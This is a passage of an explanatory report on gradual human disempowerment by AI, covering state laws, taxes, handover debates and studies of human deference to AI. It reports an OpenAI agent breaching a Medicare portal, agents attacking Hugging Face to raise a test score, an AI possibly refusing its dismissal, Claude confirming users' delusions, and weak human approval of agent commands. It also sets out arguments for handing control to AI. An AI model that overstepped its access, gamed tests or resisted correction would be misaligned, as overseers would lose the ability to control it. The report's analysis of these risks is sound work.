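The three laws do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment. They don't limit which decisions a company or government may delegate to AI, and they don't require anyone to keep the ability to take those decisions back. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident and pass every audit while its customers replaced all their managers with AI.

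Some supporters of the normal-technology view might say that lawmakers are wrong to put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against new laws aimed at catastrophes from AGI, but not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A law about lost jobs would come closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than any of the three state laws does.

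### A freeway ban and a data breach

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from running its driverless taxis on the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that in that incident a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and that the video went viral. Waymo complied and also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply.

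The DMV could act because Waymo needs its permit to operate. Officials changed the permit without having to understand the software or win a lawsuit first, and the ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. People kept control in the sense that matters here, because a public body decided where the software could drive the cars and could change that decision.

The case is weaker evidence that institutions act quickly. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and the DMV had imposed a restriction then. The cars kept entering construction zones anyway, so the problem lasted almost six months. The November order did not become public until six days after the DMV issued it.

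Stopping the cars also caused little disruption. Passengers could take another taxi, and Waymo kept driving on city streets. If driverless trucks delivered most of California's food, a freeway ban could empty the shops within days. The DMV would still have the legal power to order one, but officials would be much more reluctant to use it.

The Australian government had no permit to suspend when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, because the agent didn't need one. Bystanders could not film what the agent was doing, and the government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agents that attacked Hugging Face finished in six days, so a three-month delay would give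 a more ambitious group of agents plenty of time.

Reporting deadlines like those in California and New York might shorten such a delay, but only if the developer noticed the breach, the law counted it as a reportable incident, and someone passed the report on to the affected country. OpenAI did not discover some of its incidents until months after they happened.

By November Australia was planning tougher rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an institution to adapt like this after a small harm. Both cases involved limited damage, though, and neither shows what would happen if the first serious failure were too large to recover from. The cases suggest that existing institutions work well when a machine's mistakes are visible, a public body can withdraw its permission, and people can easily do without the machine. Gradual disempowerment would make the machine harder to do without, and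 misaligned AI would try to hide its mistakes.

### Taxing AI while governments still need workers

A tax on AI could preserve some of the money that governments now collect from workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

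Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the maximum is about 38% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 17% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%.

Irwin and colleagues propose research on a token tax to help fill the gap. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers already charge for them. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on tokens. Governments would collect it in the customer's country, so Greece or Argentina could tax the use of AI that runs in an American data centre.

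The tax would be hard to enforce. In the proposal, the cloud company that runs the model counts the tokens. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for that type of model, a method based on how Norway taxes oil companies. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably, and that a company could avoid the tax by running a model on its own machines. They also suggest that countries adopt the tax together, because the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

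The token tax would do little to keep people in their jobs, because it applies only to final consumers. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The tax is meant to raise money without discouraging businesses from investing in AI, and it does not address who makes decisions.

A state that relied on revenue from AI could also lose its incentive to look after its citizens, a problem known as the intelligence curse, so Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass the tax before that happens. A tax on consumers has one advantage over an oil royalty, since a government that relies on it needs people who can afford to buy things. But a later government could still spend the revenue on something other than its citizens.

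Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that researchers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping people and AI work together, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. If researchers changed what they build, employers would keep needing people, who would keep the influence that comes from being needed. This would work only if teams of people and AI stayed competitive with AI systems working alone.

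### Why governments may act too late

All of these proposals depend on governments acting before the harm is obvious. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that they usually won't, and that this speeds up people's loss of influence. AI systems that select news for attention favour sudden, emotional events, so politicians spend their time and money on those. For example, a video of a robotaxi dodging the police becomes popular, while few people notice a ministry slowly losing its best forecasters. As each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, the ministry gets worse at judging what its AI systems recommend, and handing them the next decision looks sensible. The systems may also still reflect the values of the year they were built, and by the time voters object, nobody in government knows how to change them.

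In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as ways to challenge AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. These numbers follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how fast a real government would decline. Governments sometimes act early. The three American states passed their laws before any AI catastrophe, and countries agreed to protect the ozone layer although most people couldn't see the damage.

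Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for preventing long-term harms, which politicians could change only with a supermajority. Sahoo would also require human deliberation on some major decisions, whatever the AI recommended. Unlike the state laws, this rule would specify who decides. Officials could still follow the AI's advice every time, as SKAI's directors might, so the rule would have to make them work through a decision themselves.

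Sahoo accepts that all this would be slow and wasteful, and doesn't claim that people would make better decisions than AI. The reason to make people deliberate is that they lose the ability if they stop. Citizens would put up with some worse decisions so that they could still govern themselves later. Anyone who cares mainly about how good the decisions are may not think that worthwhile.

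## The case that control by AI could be acceptable

Some writers care mainly about how good the decisions are. They reject the last step of Grace, Young and Hart's argument, which says that a future people do not control will be bad by human values. Well-aligned AI might choose better for people than they choose for themselves. A peaceful loss of human influence might also be good overall if AI systems have lives worth caring about. Alternatively, AI systems might gain enormous power without taking any from people. Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

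### Could AI choose better than people do?

Davidson has suggested that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could serve people better than their own choices. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a much longer case for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He was a visiting scholar at Forethought, where Davidson works. He argues that AI could surpass people in virtue as well as in intelligence and speed, because developers can aim for honesty and compassion directly, whereas evolution was not directed at either. Karnofsky's point about graders is a reason to doubt this, since developers can only reward what looks like virtue. Adelstein accepts that nobody should hand over control before solving alignment.

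He also explains why he wouldn't keep people in charge and give them AI advisers. A beginner with a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would only make Carlsen play worse. People would also ignore advice they disliked. For example, he thinks most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI recommended drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, which make up most sentient beings. The chess comparison works because both players agree on what counts as winning, but people who ignored the advice about wild animals might understand it and want something else.

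Bentham's Bulldog thinks the stakes are enormous because moral theories disagree so sharply about the best use of a galaxy. Under totalism, a population's value is its total welfare, so the best world might contain a vast number of barely happy lives. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold, so that same world could be worse than an empty one. If there is no correct theory for AI to find, he would have it act like a parliament. If 50% of people would become totalists after ideal reflection, totalists would get half the seats. He guesses that this compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the ideal, and that a future left to human control would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

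Nobody knows whether AI could do the philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives maybe 60% odds that the world could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and leaves open when that might happen. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no similar check for ethics. One proposed test is to ask professional philosophers whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best human philosophers, but those who disagree about totalism might judge the AI partly by whether it took their side.

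### Barnett's case for a peaceful handover

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial standpoint, which gives no special weight to being human. His argument doesn't depend on AI choosing well on people's behalf. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the industrial revolution, but they didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. Barnett asks readers to consider everyone else too, because AI systems may turn out to be beings whose interests matter. He also compares AI systems to children, whom most parents want to see grow up and pursue their own goals.

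Barnett expects the law to protect people. Retirees live comfortably without working, and people today don't expect the rest of society to rob them, even though its combined power far exceeds any individual's. In the earlier example of AI-directed capital, the capital that people directed kept growing while its share of the total fell, which Barnett could take as good news.

Critics have asked him what people could offer in trade once machines do almost everything better, and whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. He answers that people could trade land, businesses and investments, but this helps only those who own some. The question about chimpanzees is harder for him, because the strong can enforce property rights among themselves without extending them to the weak. European settlers often enforced each other's land titles while ignoring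 the claims of the people already living there.

His argument also depends on whether AI systems have experiences or interests of their own. If they don't, people would lose influence and nobody would gain from it. If they do, their numbers could matter a great deal. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and suggests giving such minds political rights. They would then eventually make nearly all decisions, in keeping with the liberal tradition. But letting digital minds vote would create an opportunity for fraud, since a company that could copy a loyal AI voter a million times overnight could win almost any election.

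### Gaining power without taking it from people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks whether people must lose power if AI gains it. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer can do more because she becomes rich, and her patients can do more too. Illegitimate power over someone always means that person loses power. The usual argument that AI would seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument concerns the power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people would become powerless.

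AI systems could still take power from people, either by using up scarce resources such as land or by using what they had gained to control people. Bales argues that this depends largely on how large their goals are. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, has far more use for resources than one whose goal is to give good advice on a single share trade in the next minute. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a small goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, because those agents were mostly trying to get a better test score.

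AI systems would have the most reason to control people if they could overpower them but still needed their work or feared their resistance. Weaker systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones might not need to. Bales calls the range between them a "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even within it, AI systems might prefer to trade, as countries often do, because fighting is risky and uses up resources. A system with unlimited goals could still take the land and energy people need, without giving them orders. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if AI systems have such goals and are vastly more capable than people, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

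He also imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in almost everything that happened. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it would be bad. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a very similar bargain, in which people keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while AI decides what happens to the rest. He thinks most people care little about distant galaxies.

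Bales accepts that it might be just for AI systems with moral status to have more influence if they already lived among people and outnumbered them. But that wouldn't make it desirable to create them in the first place, which also weakens Barnett's case. Similarly, parents owe their grown children a say in how the country is run, but this doesn't mean they owed it to those children to have them.

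### Protected but powerless

An engineer at a leading AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that humanity would end up under the permanent rule of a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes people in such a future as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also criticises the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

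Her objection applies even if the AI keeps every promise. If a guardian chose a woman's career and husband, and always chose better than she would have, her life might go very well, but many people would still think she had lost something important. They value self-government for its own sake as well as for its good results.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He argues that few people object to children being unable to vote, and that nobody thinks the public must have a say before researchers decide which cancer treatments to develop. These examples are weaker than they look, because children later get the vote and cancer patients can refuse treatment. He also argues that leaving people in charge might disenfranchise far more beings, if most future minds are digital and people deny them any rights. That argument is stronger, although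 people could also avoid the problem by creating fewer digital minds.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that people have a single will for an AI to serve. He describes every person and every society as a coalition of conflicting wishes. A permanent settlement between them would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. The parliament of moral theories is a partial answer, since every theory with enough support would get some seats. But the seats would represent what people would believe after ideal reflection, so someone whose actual beliefs didn't survive that reflection would get no seats and couldn't campaign for any later.

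The dispute is now public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, quotes Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had denied that he or his company supports one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the company leaders who reject a handover have nothing better to offer. For example, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants aligned AI to monitor other systems so that people can stay in charge, but this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad. If he is right, people who want to keep self-government would have to give up everything superintelligent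 AI might do for them, including curing diseases.

### Would an unplanned handover be a good one?

Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that AI systems weren't scheming before handing over most decisions to them. He would also want them to be good at philosophy, far more intelligent than people, stable in their preferences and willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would first need to have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. He says current systems lack stable preferences, and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 make it hard to argue that there is strong evidence they aren't scheming.

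Competition selects for very little of this. The faster firms in the invented industry could have used software with terrible moral judgement as long as customers kept buying. The case for handing control to wise AI therefore gives little reason to expect a good outcome by default. Bentham's Bulldog himself says he worries about amoral, profit-maximising AI taking over most of the world's resources. *For A Deep Reflection*, also on his blog, opposes letting "accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors" transform the universe.

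Bentham's Bulldog still hopes that a gradual handover could turn out well. Forethought lists gradual disempowerment among the political forms a handover might take, alongside elected AI representatives. He expects that at some points somebody will have to choose deliberately, for instance whether AI should control the legal system, and people could then check whether his conditions were met. But there might be no such point if judges signed more and more of what AI systems drafted. He is also wary of making it harder for AI to take government decisions, because that could prevent a good handover. Kulveit and colleagues want mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, so the two sides disagree about what governments should do now.

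### If it turns out to be a mistake

An AI that had governed well for decades could still go wrong. People who had given up oversight could not know whether it was still using its power in their interests. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports this as one of Teslo's main concerns, along with the fear that later generations could not make their own choices.

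Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people is risky too, since they have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. If a handover came early, he would ideally make it reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If that process worked, people would only have delegated their decisions. But they would need to keep enough skill to govern without the AI, and the AI would have to accept its dismissal. It might refuse if people had appointed it to prevent moral errors and it judged its removal to be a very serious moral error.

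He also expects people to find out fairly soon after building advanced AI whether they have solved alignment. That is a reason to wait, because people who keep control can still hand it over later. The case for handing it over sooner is that some dangers may develop too fast for people to handle.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more limited arrangement. AI systems would deal with the risks from powerful AI, while people kept their options open and stayed in control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern Earth. These roles would be hard to separate, because deciding which risks to accept also depends on what people value. For example, an AI that banned a dangerous technology worldwide would also be deciding much about how Earth is governed.

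### What more data could settle

A rough calculation helps separate the facts from the values. Let the results of human control be worth 1, those of a failed handover 0 and those of a successful one 10, in line with the guess that human control would achieve less than a tenth as much. Write $p$ for the chance of success and $s$ for whatever self-government is worth in itself. A handover is then the better choice if

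$$10p > 1 + s.$$

Someone who sets $s$ at zero would accept a handover with any chance of success above 10%. If $s$ is 4, the chance has to be above 50%, and if $s$ is 9 or more, even certain success isn't enough. The value of 10 for a successful handover is also partly a value judgement, since it depends on counting vast numbers of happy digital minds as a great good. For someone who cares mainly about people on Earth, a successful handover might be worth only 1.5, and the chance would have to be above 67% even with $s$ at zero.

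| Claim | What evidence could help settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI could choose better than people | Whether AI systems behave well when nobody is watching, and whether their plans work | Which results count as better, and how much self-government matters |
| Peaceful disempowerment could be good | Whether courts keep protecting people's property, and perhaps whether AI systems have experiences | Whether people may put human interests first |
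| AI could gain power without people losing theirs | How large AI systems' goals are, and whether they prefer trade to force | Whether governing only Earth would be enough |

Suppose an AI ran a town for 20 years, and its residents became healthier, richer and happier than their neighbours. This would be good evidence about $p$, at least for towns. Teslo could accept these results and still object that the residents didn't govern themselves. If the residents said in a survey that they were content, that wouldn't settle the matter either, because the AI might have caused their contentment. Even if it hadn't, their answers wouldn't show that everyone else should value what they did.

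Bentham's Bulldog hopes that good philosophy could resolve such disagreements, and that AI will be better at philosophy than people are. Perhaps an AI will find an argument about self-government that persuades both sides. If the argument persuaded only one side, the other would have to decide whether to trust the AI's judgment about whether people should defer to AI.

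## How much decision-making people have already handed over

Some people already let AI settle moral questions for them. They ask a chatbot whether they were wrong in an argument or whether to leave a partner, and they accept its answer. The largest study of such conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic published with three colleagues in January 2026. Two of them had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

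### Individuals

Sharma's team studied what they call situational disempowerment, which concerns a person's own judgement, not power over institutions. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might wrongly tell her the forest is scrubland, press her to put the economy ahead of wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her views.

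A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, the rating was mild if Claude left a wrong statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, it was mild if a user asked "should I send this now?" and severe if they left many decisions in several parts of life to Claude.

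Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What Claude could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

People hand over single decisions far more often than they hand over the running of their lives. For actions, moderate cases were about 53 times as common as severe ones, whereas for beliefs they were only about five times as common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

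In some of the severe cases, users said that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude scripted whole exchanges between users and their romantic partners, including when to send each message, and users seem to have copied the messages word for word. About 1 in 2,100 of the conversations studied showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, and some of these users later wrote that "it wasn't me". Claude rarely pushed anyone into this; users asked what to do and seldom argued with the answer.

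Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations favorably. This matters because developers train models partly on human ratings. Sharma's team tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic trains on such preferences, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering ones were, so the scoring neither reinforced users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

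The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers measured this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary ones for long. People may have become more willing to discuss painful subjects with Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have submitted fewer complaints about them, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

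None of this shows that anyone's judgement has got worse for good. The study treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asked for a script in March was writing his own messages again by June. It also doesn't compare these users with people who took the same problem to a friend or other adviser. Losing a skill counts as disempowering in the study only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count for someone who has GPS. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe. To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided judgement over months or years and compare them with people who didn't use an assistant.

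### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments can show whether people notice when AI is wrong, because the researchers know the right answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that test whether they override their first intuition. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time (Futurism, *Just Giving Up*). Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

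Money and immediate feedback helped only partly. In another of their experiments, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised how often people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

Admitting ignorance is often the sensible response to a hard question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following it was never a good policy. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with only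 6% for people who could ask it.

In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while people's average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each right answer and took 10 cents for each wrong one, people with AI got 17% right, still well below the 28% that people without AI got right with no money at stake. The last experiment showed the AI's advice automatically, as search engines now do, and willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 35% to 1%.

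People might judge an assistant's advice better once they have some experience of how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave each participant five conversations with the same assistant about hard reasoning questions. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record had made no difference. AI advisers were also more persuasive than human ones (83% versus 65%).

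People can also reject too much AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. They followed bad advice or rejected good advice in 36% of trials, while someone who always followed the AI would have acted on bad advice in 25%. Giving participants the final say probably made the results worse.

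Answering film trivia is very different from running a company, and several of these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than a good assistant would be. Deferring to AI does much less harm when the AI is usually right. The need for feedback is the more worrying finding, because it doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. A programmer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, but SKAI's directors might wait ten years to learn whether its advice about a pipeline was sound. Until then, they would have little more to go on than the participants who got no feedback.

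### Companies

In companies, AI has so far changed what people do more than who is in charge. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study, partly funded by Google, of more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. For example, doctors check notes that AI writes from a recording of the visit, and lawyers review clauses that AI picks out of contracts. The study found no significant layoffs linked to the tools. It also found that employers had a lot of freedom in how they used them.

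Some companies used that freedom to limit what AI could decide. One technology company let a language model sort customers' questions but not answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. An older, simpler program then sent a fixed reply for each type of question.

Supervision like this depends on people who could do the work themselves. At the drug company BMS, employees compile drug approval applications from the work of many experts. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could not rely on AI for this because she couldn't tell whether its answers were right, while an experienced colleague could correct them. But people gain experience largely by doing the job, and the study found no consistent answer on whether these tools help beginners learn or merely let them perform as if they had learned.

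In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the loss of human oversight reinforces itself. They apply to AI agents what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". This position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about older kinds of automation.

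The companies in the MIT study were mostly large and well established, and they started to discuss AI agents only near its end. Armstrong and Shah saw agents as a small step beyond the software that already handled routine office work. They also pointed out that bigger changes might come from new companies that organise work completely differently.

#### What coding agents' records show

Programmers have adopted AI agents the most, and their tools keep detailed records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the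 decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

Experts delegated more to Claude than novices did. Each expert instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people also gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience with it. New users let Claude work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems.

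The typical turn, in which Claude works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Across other software built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about control, since people can undo most of what agents do even if they never approved it. But both percentages are Claude's own estimates, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

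People can approve an AI's actions while exercising little control over them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That number alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

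An automatic AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers in August 2026, so for many users an AI system now approves the AI's actions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that requiring human approval can be a weak safeguard. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they do use their judgement when a question seems big enough to be worth their time.

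#### Rewriting a program nobody could read

In some software projects, people have handled almost none of the detail. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, so the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute without a break to read it all in 11 eight-hour days.

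*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub, which hosts software projects. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work of rebuilding the software that runs the company's own coding agent. The rebuild took about three and a half months, came to more than 800,000 lines of code and cost about \$120,000 in AI fees. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

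These engineers gave up control over nearly every line of code but still controlled the result, because each could check the new program against one that already worked and could have kept using the old one if the rewrite had failed. Few decisions outside software can be checked so easily. A board that asks AI for a ten-year strategy has no strategy it already knows to be right to compare it with, and it can't repeat the decade if the strategy fails.

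### Governments

Politicians mostly use AI in ways that leave them free to ignore it. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to help write their speeches. In both cases, outsiders can't tell how often the politicians reject what the AI suggests.

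AI has a more direct influence when it drafts laws. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to old ones, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by 70%. The country's leaders still have to approve every law. But a clause the AI drafts stays in unless somebody objects, and faster drafting gives officials more text to review in less time.

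In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. Medicare's administrators said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision to refuse payment. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to recommend refusals. A clinician who sees hundreds of recommendations a week could easily end up like Anthropic's testers. How often she overturns recommendations, and whether she overturns the right ones, would be much better evidence of who decides than her signature.

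As Mitchell and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that the people overseeing them must be able to override them and to stay alert to the habit of trusting them too much. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this for every decision. For example, an official who has 90 seconds per case has little time to judge whether to override the system.

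Kazakhstan has given an AI system, SKAI, a board seat, and Albania has made another, Diella, a minister. The Medicare trial gives AI no such title, but it is probably a better guide to how governments could lose control, because it uses AI in thousands of small decisions that are each signed by a person.

### When handing over tasks becomes losing control

In most of these cases, people still choose the goal, such as what program to build, which patient to treat or what a law should achieve, and AI does much of the rest. The clearest exceptions are personal decisions. When someone asks Claude whether her marriage is worth saving, the question is about what she wants, and about 1 in 190 conversations had moderate or severe potential for Claude's values to replace the user's. These people keep their votes and their bank accounts, so they aren't disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.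 But if voters let AI tell them what matters, their votes would reflect their own values less.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) lists measures that Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track, including AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions and its use in making policy and law. These would show how much people have delegated to AI, but they can't settle whether people have lost control of the goals, because they don't show whether owners and voters could still reverse the delegation.

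A better measurement would test whether people can still change the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests several ways to do this for AI agents at financial firms. A firm can record how long people take over each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It can slip serious mistakes into the proposals, with a block to stop them from doing harm, and count how many the reviewers catch. When an agent hands a job back to a person, the firm can time how long it takes before the person is competently in control. Similar tests could work for a ministry or a board:

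| Test | Result if people have only delegated | Result if they are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a serious mistake in the AI's proposals | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers miss most of them, and miss more each year |
| Switch the AI off for a week without warning | Work slows down but continues | Nobody knows how to do the work |
| Overrule the AI on a major decision and check a year later | The organisation did what people chose | The organisation has drifted back to what the AI recommended |
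| Have people write down their choice before they see the AI's | They change their minds mostly when the AI is right | They change their minds whichever way the AI points |

Each test needs a comparison, because people were never perfect supervisors. Boards approved their managers' bad plans long before AI, and a ministry would also struggle if it lost its 20 most experienced officials for a week. A single bad result would therefore prove little, but repeating the same test every few years could show a trend.

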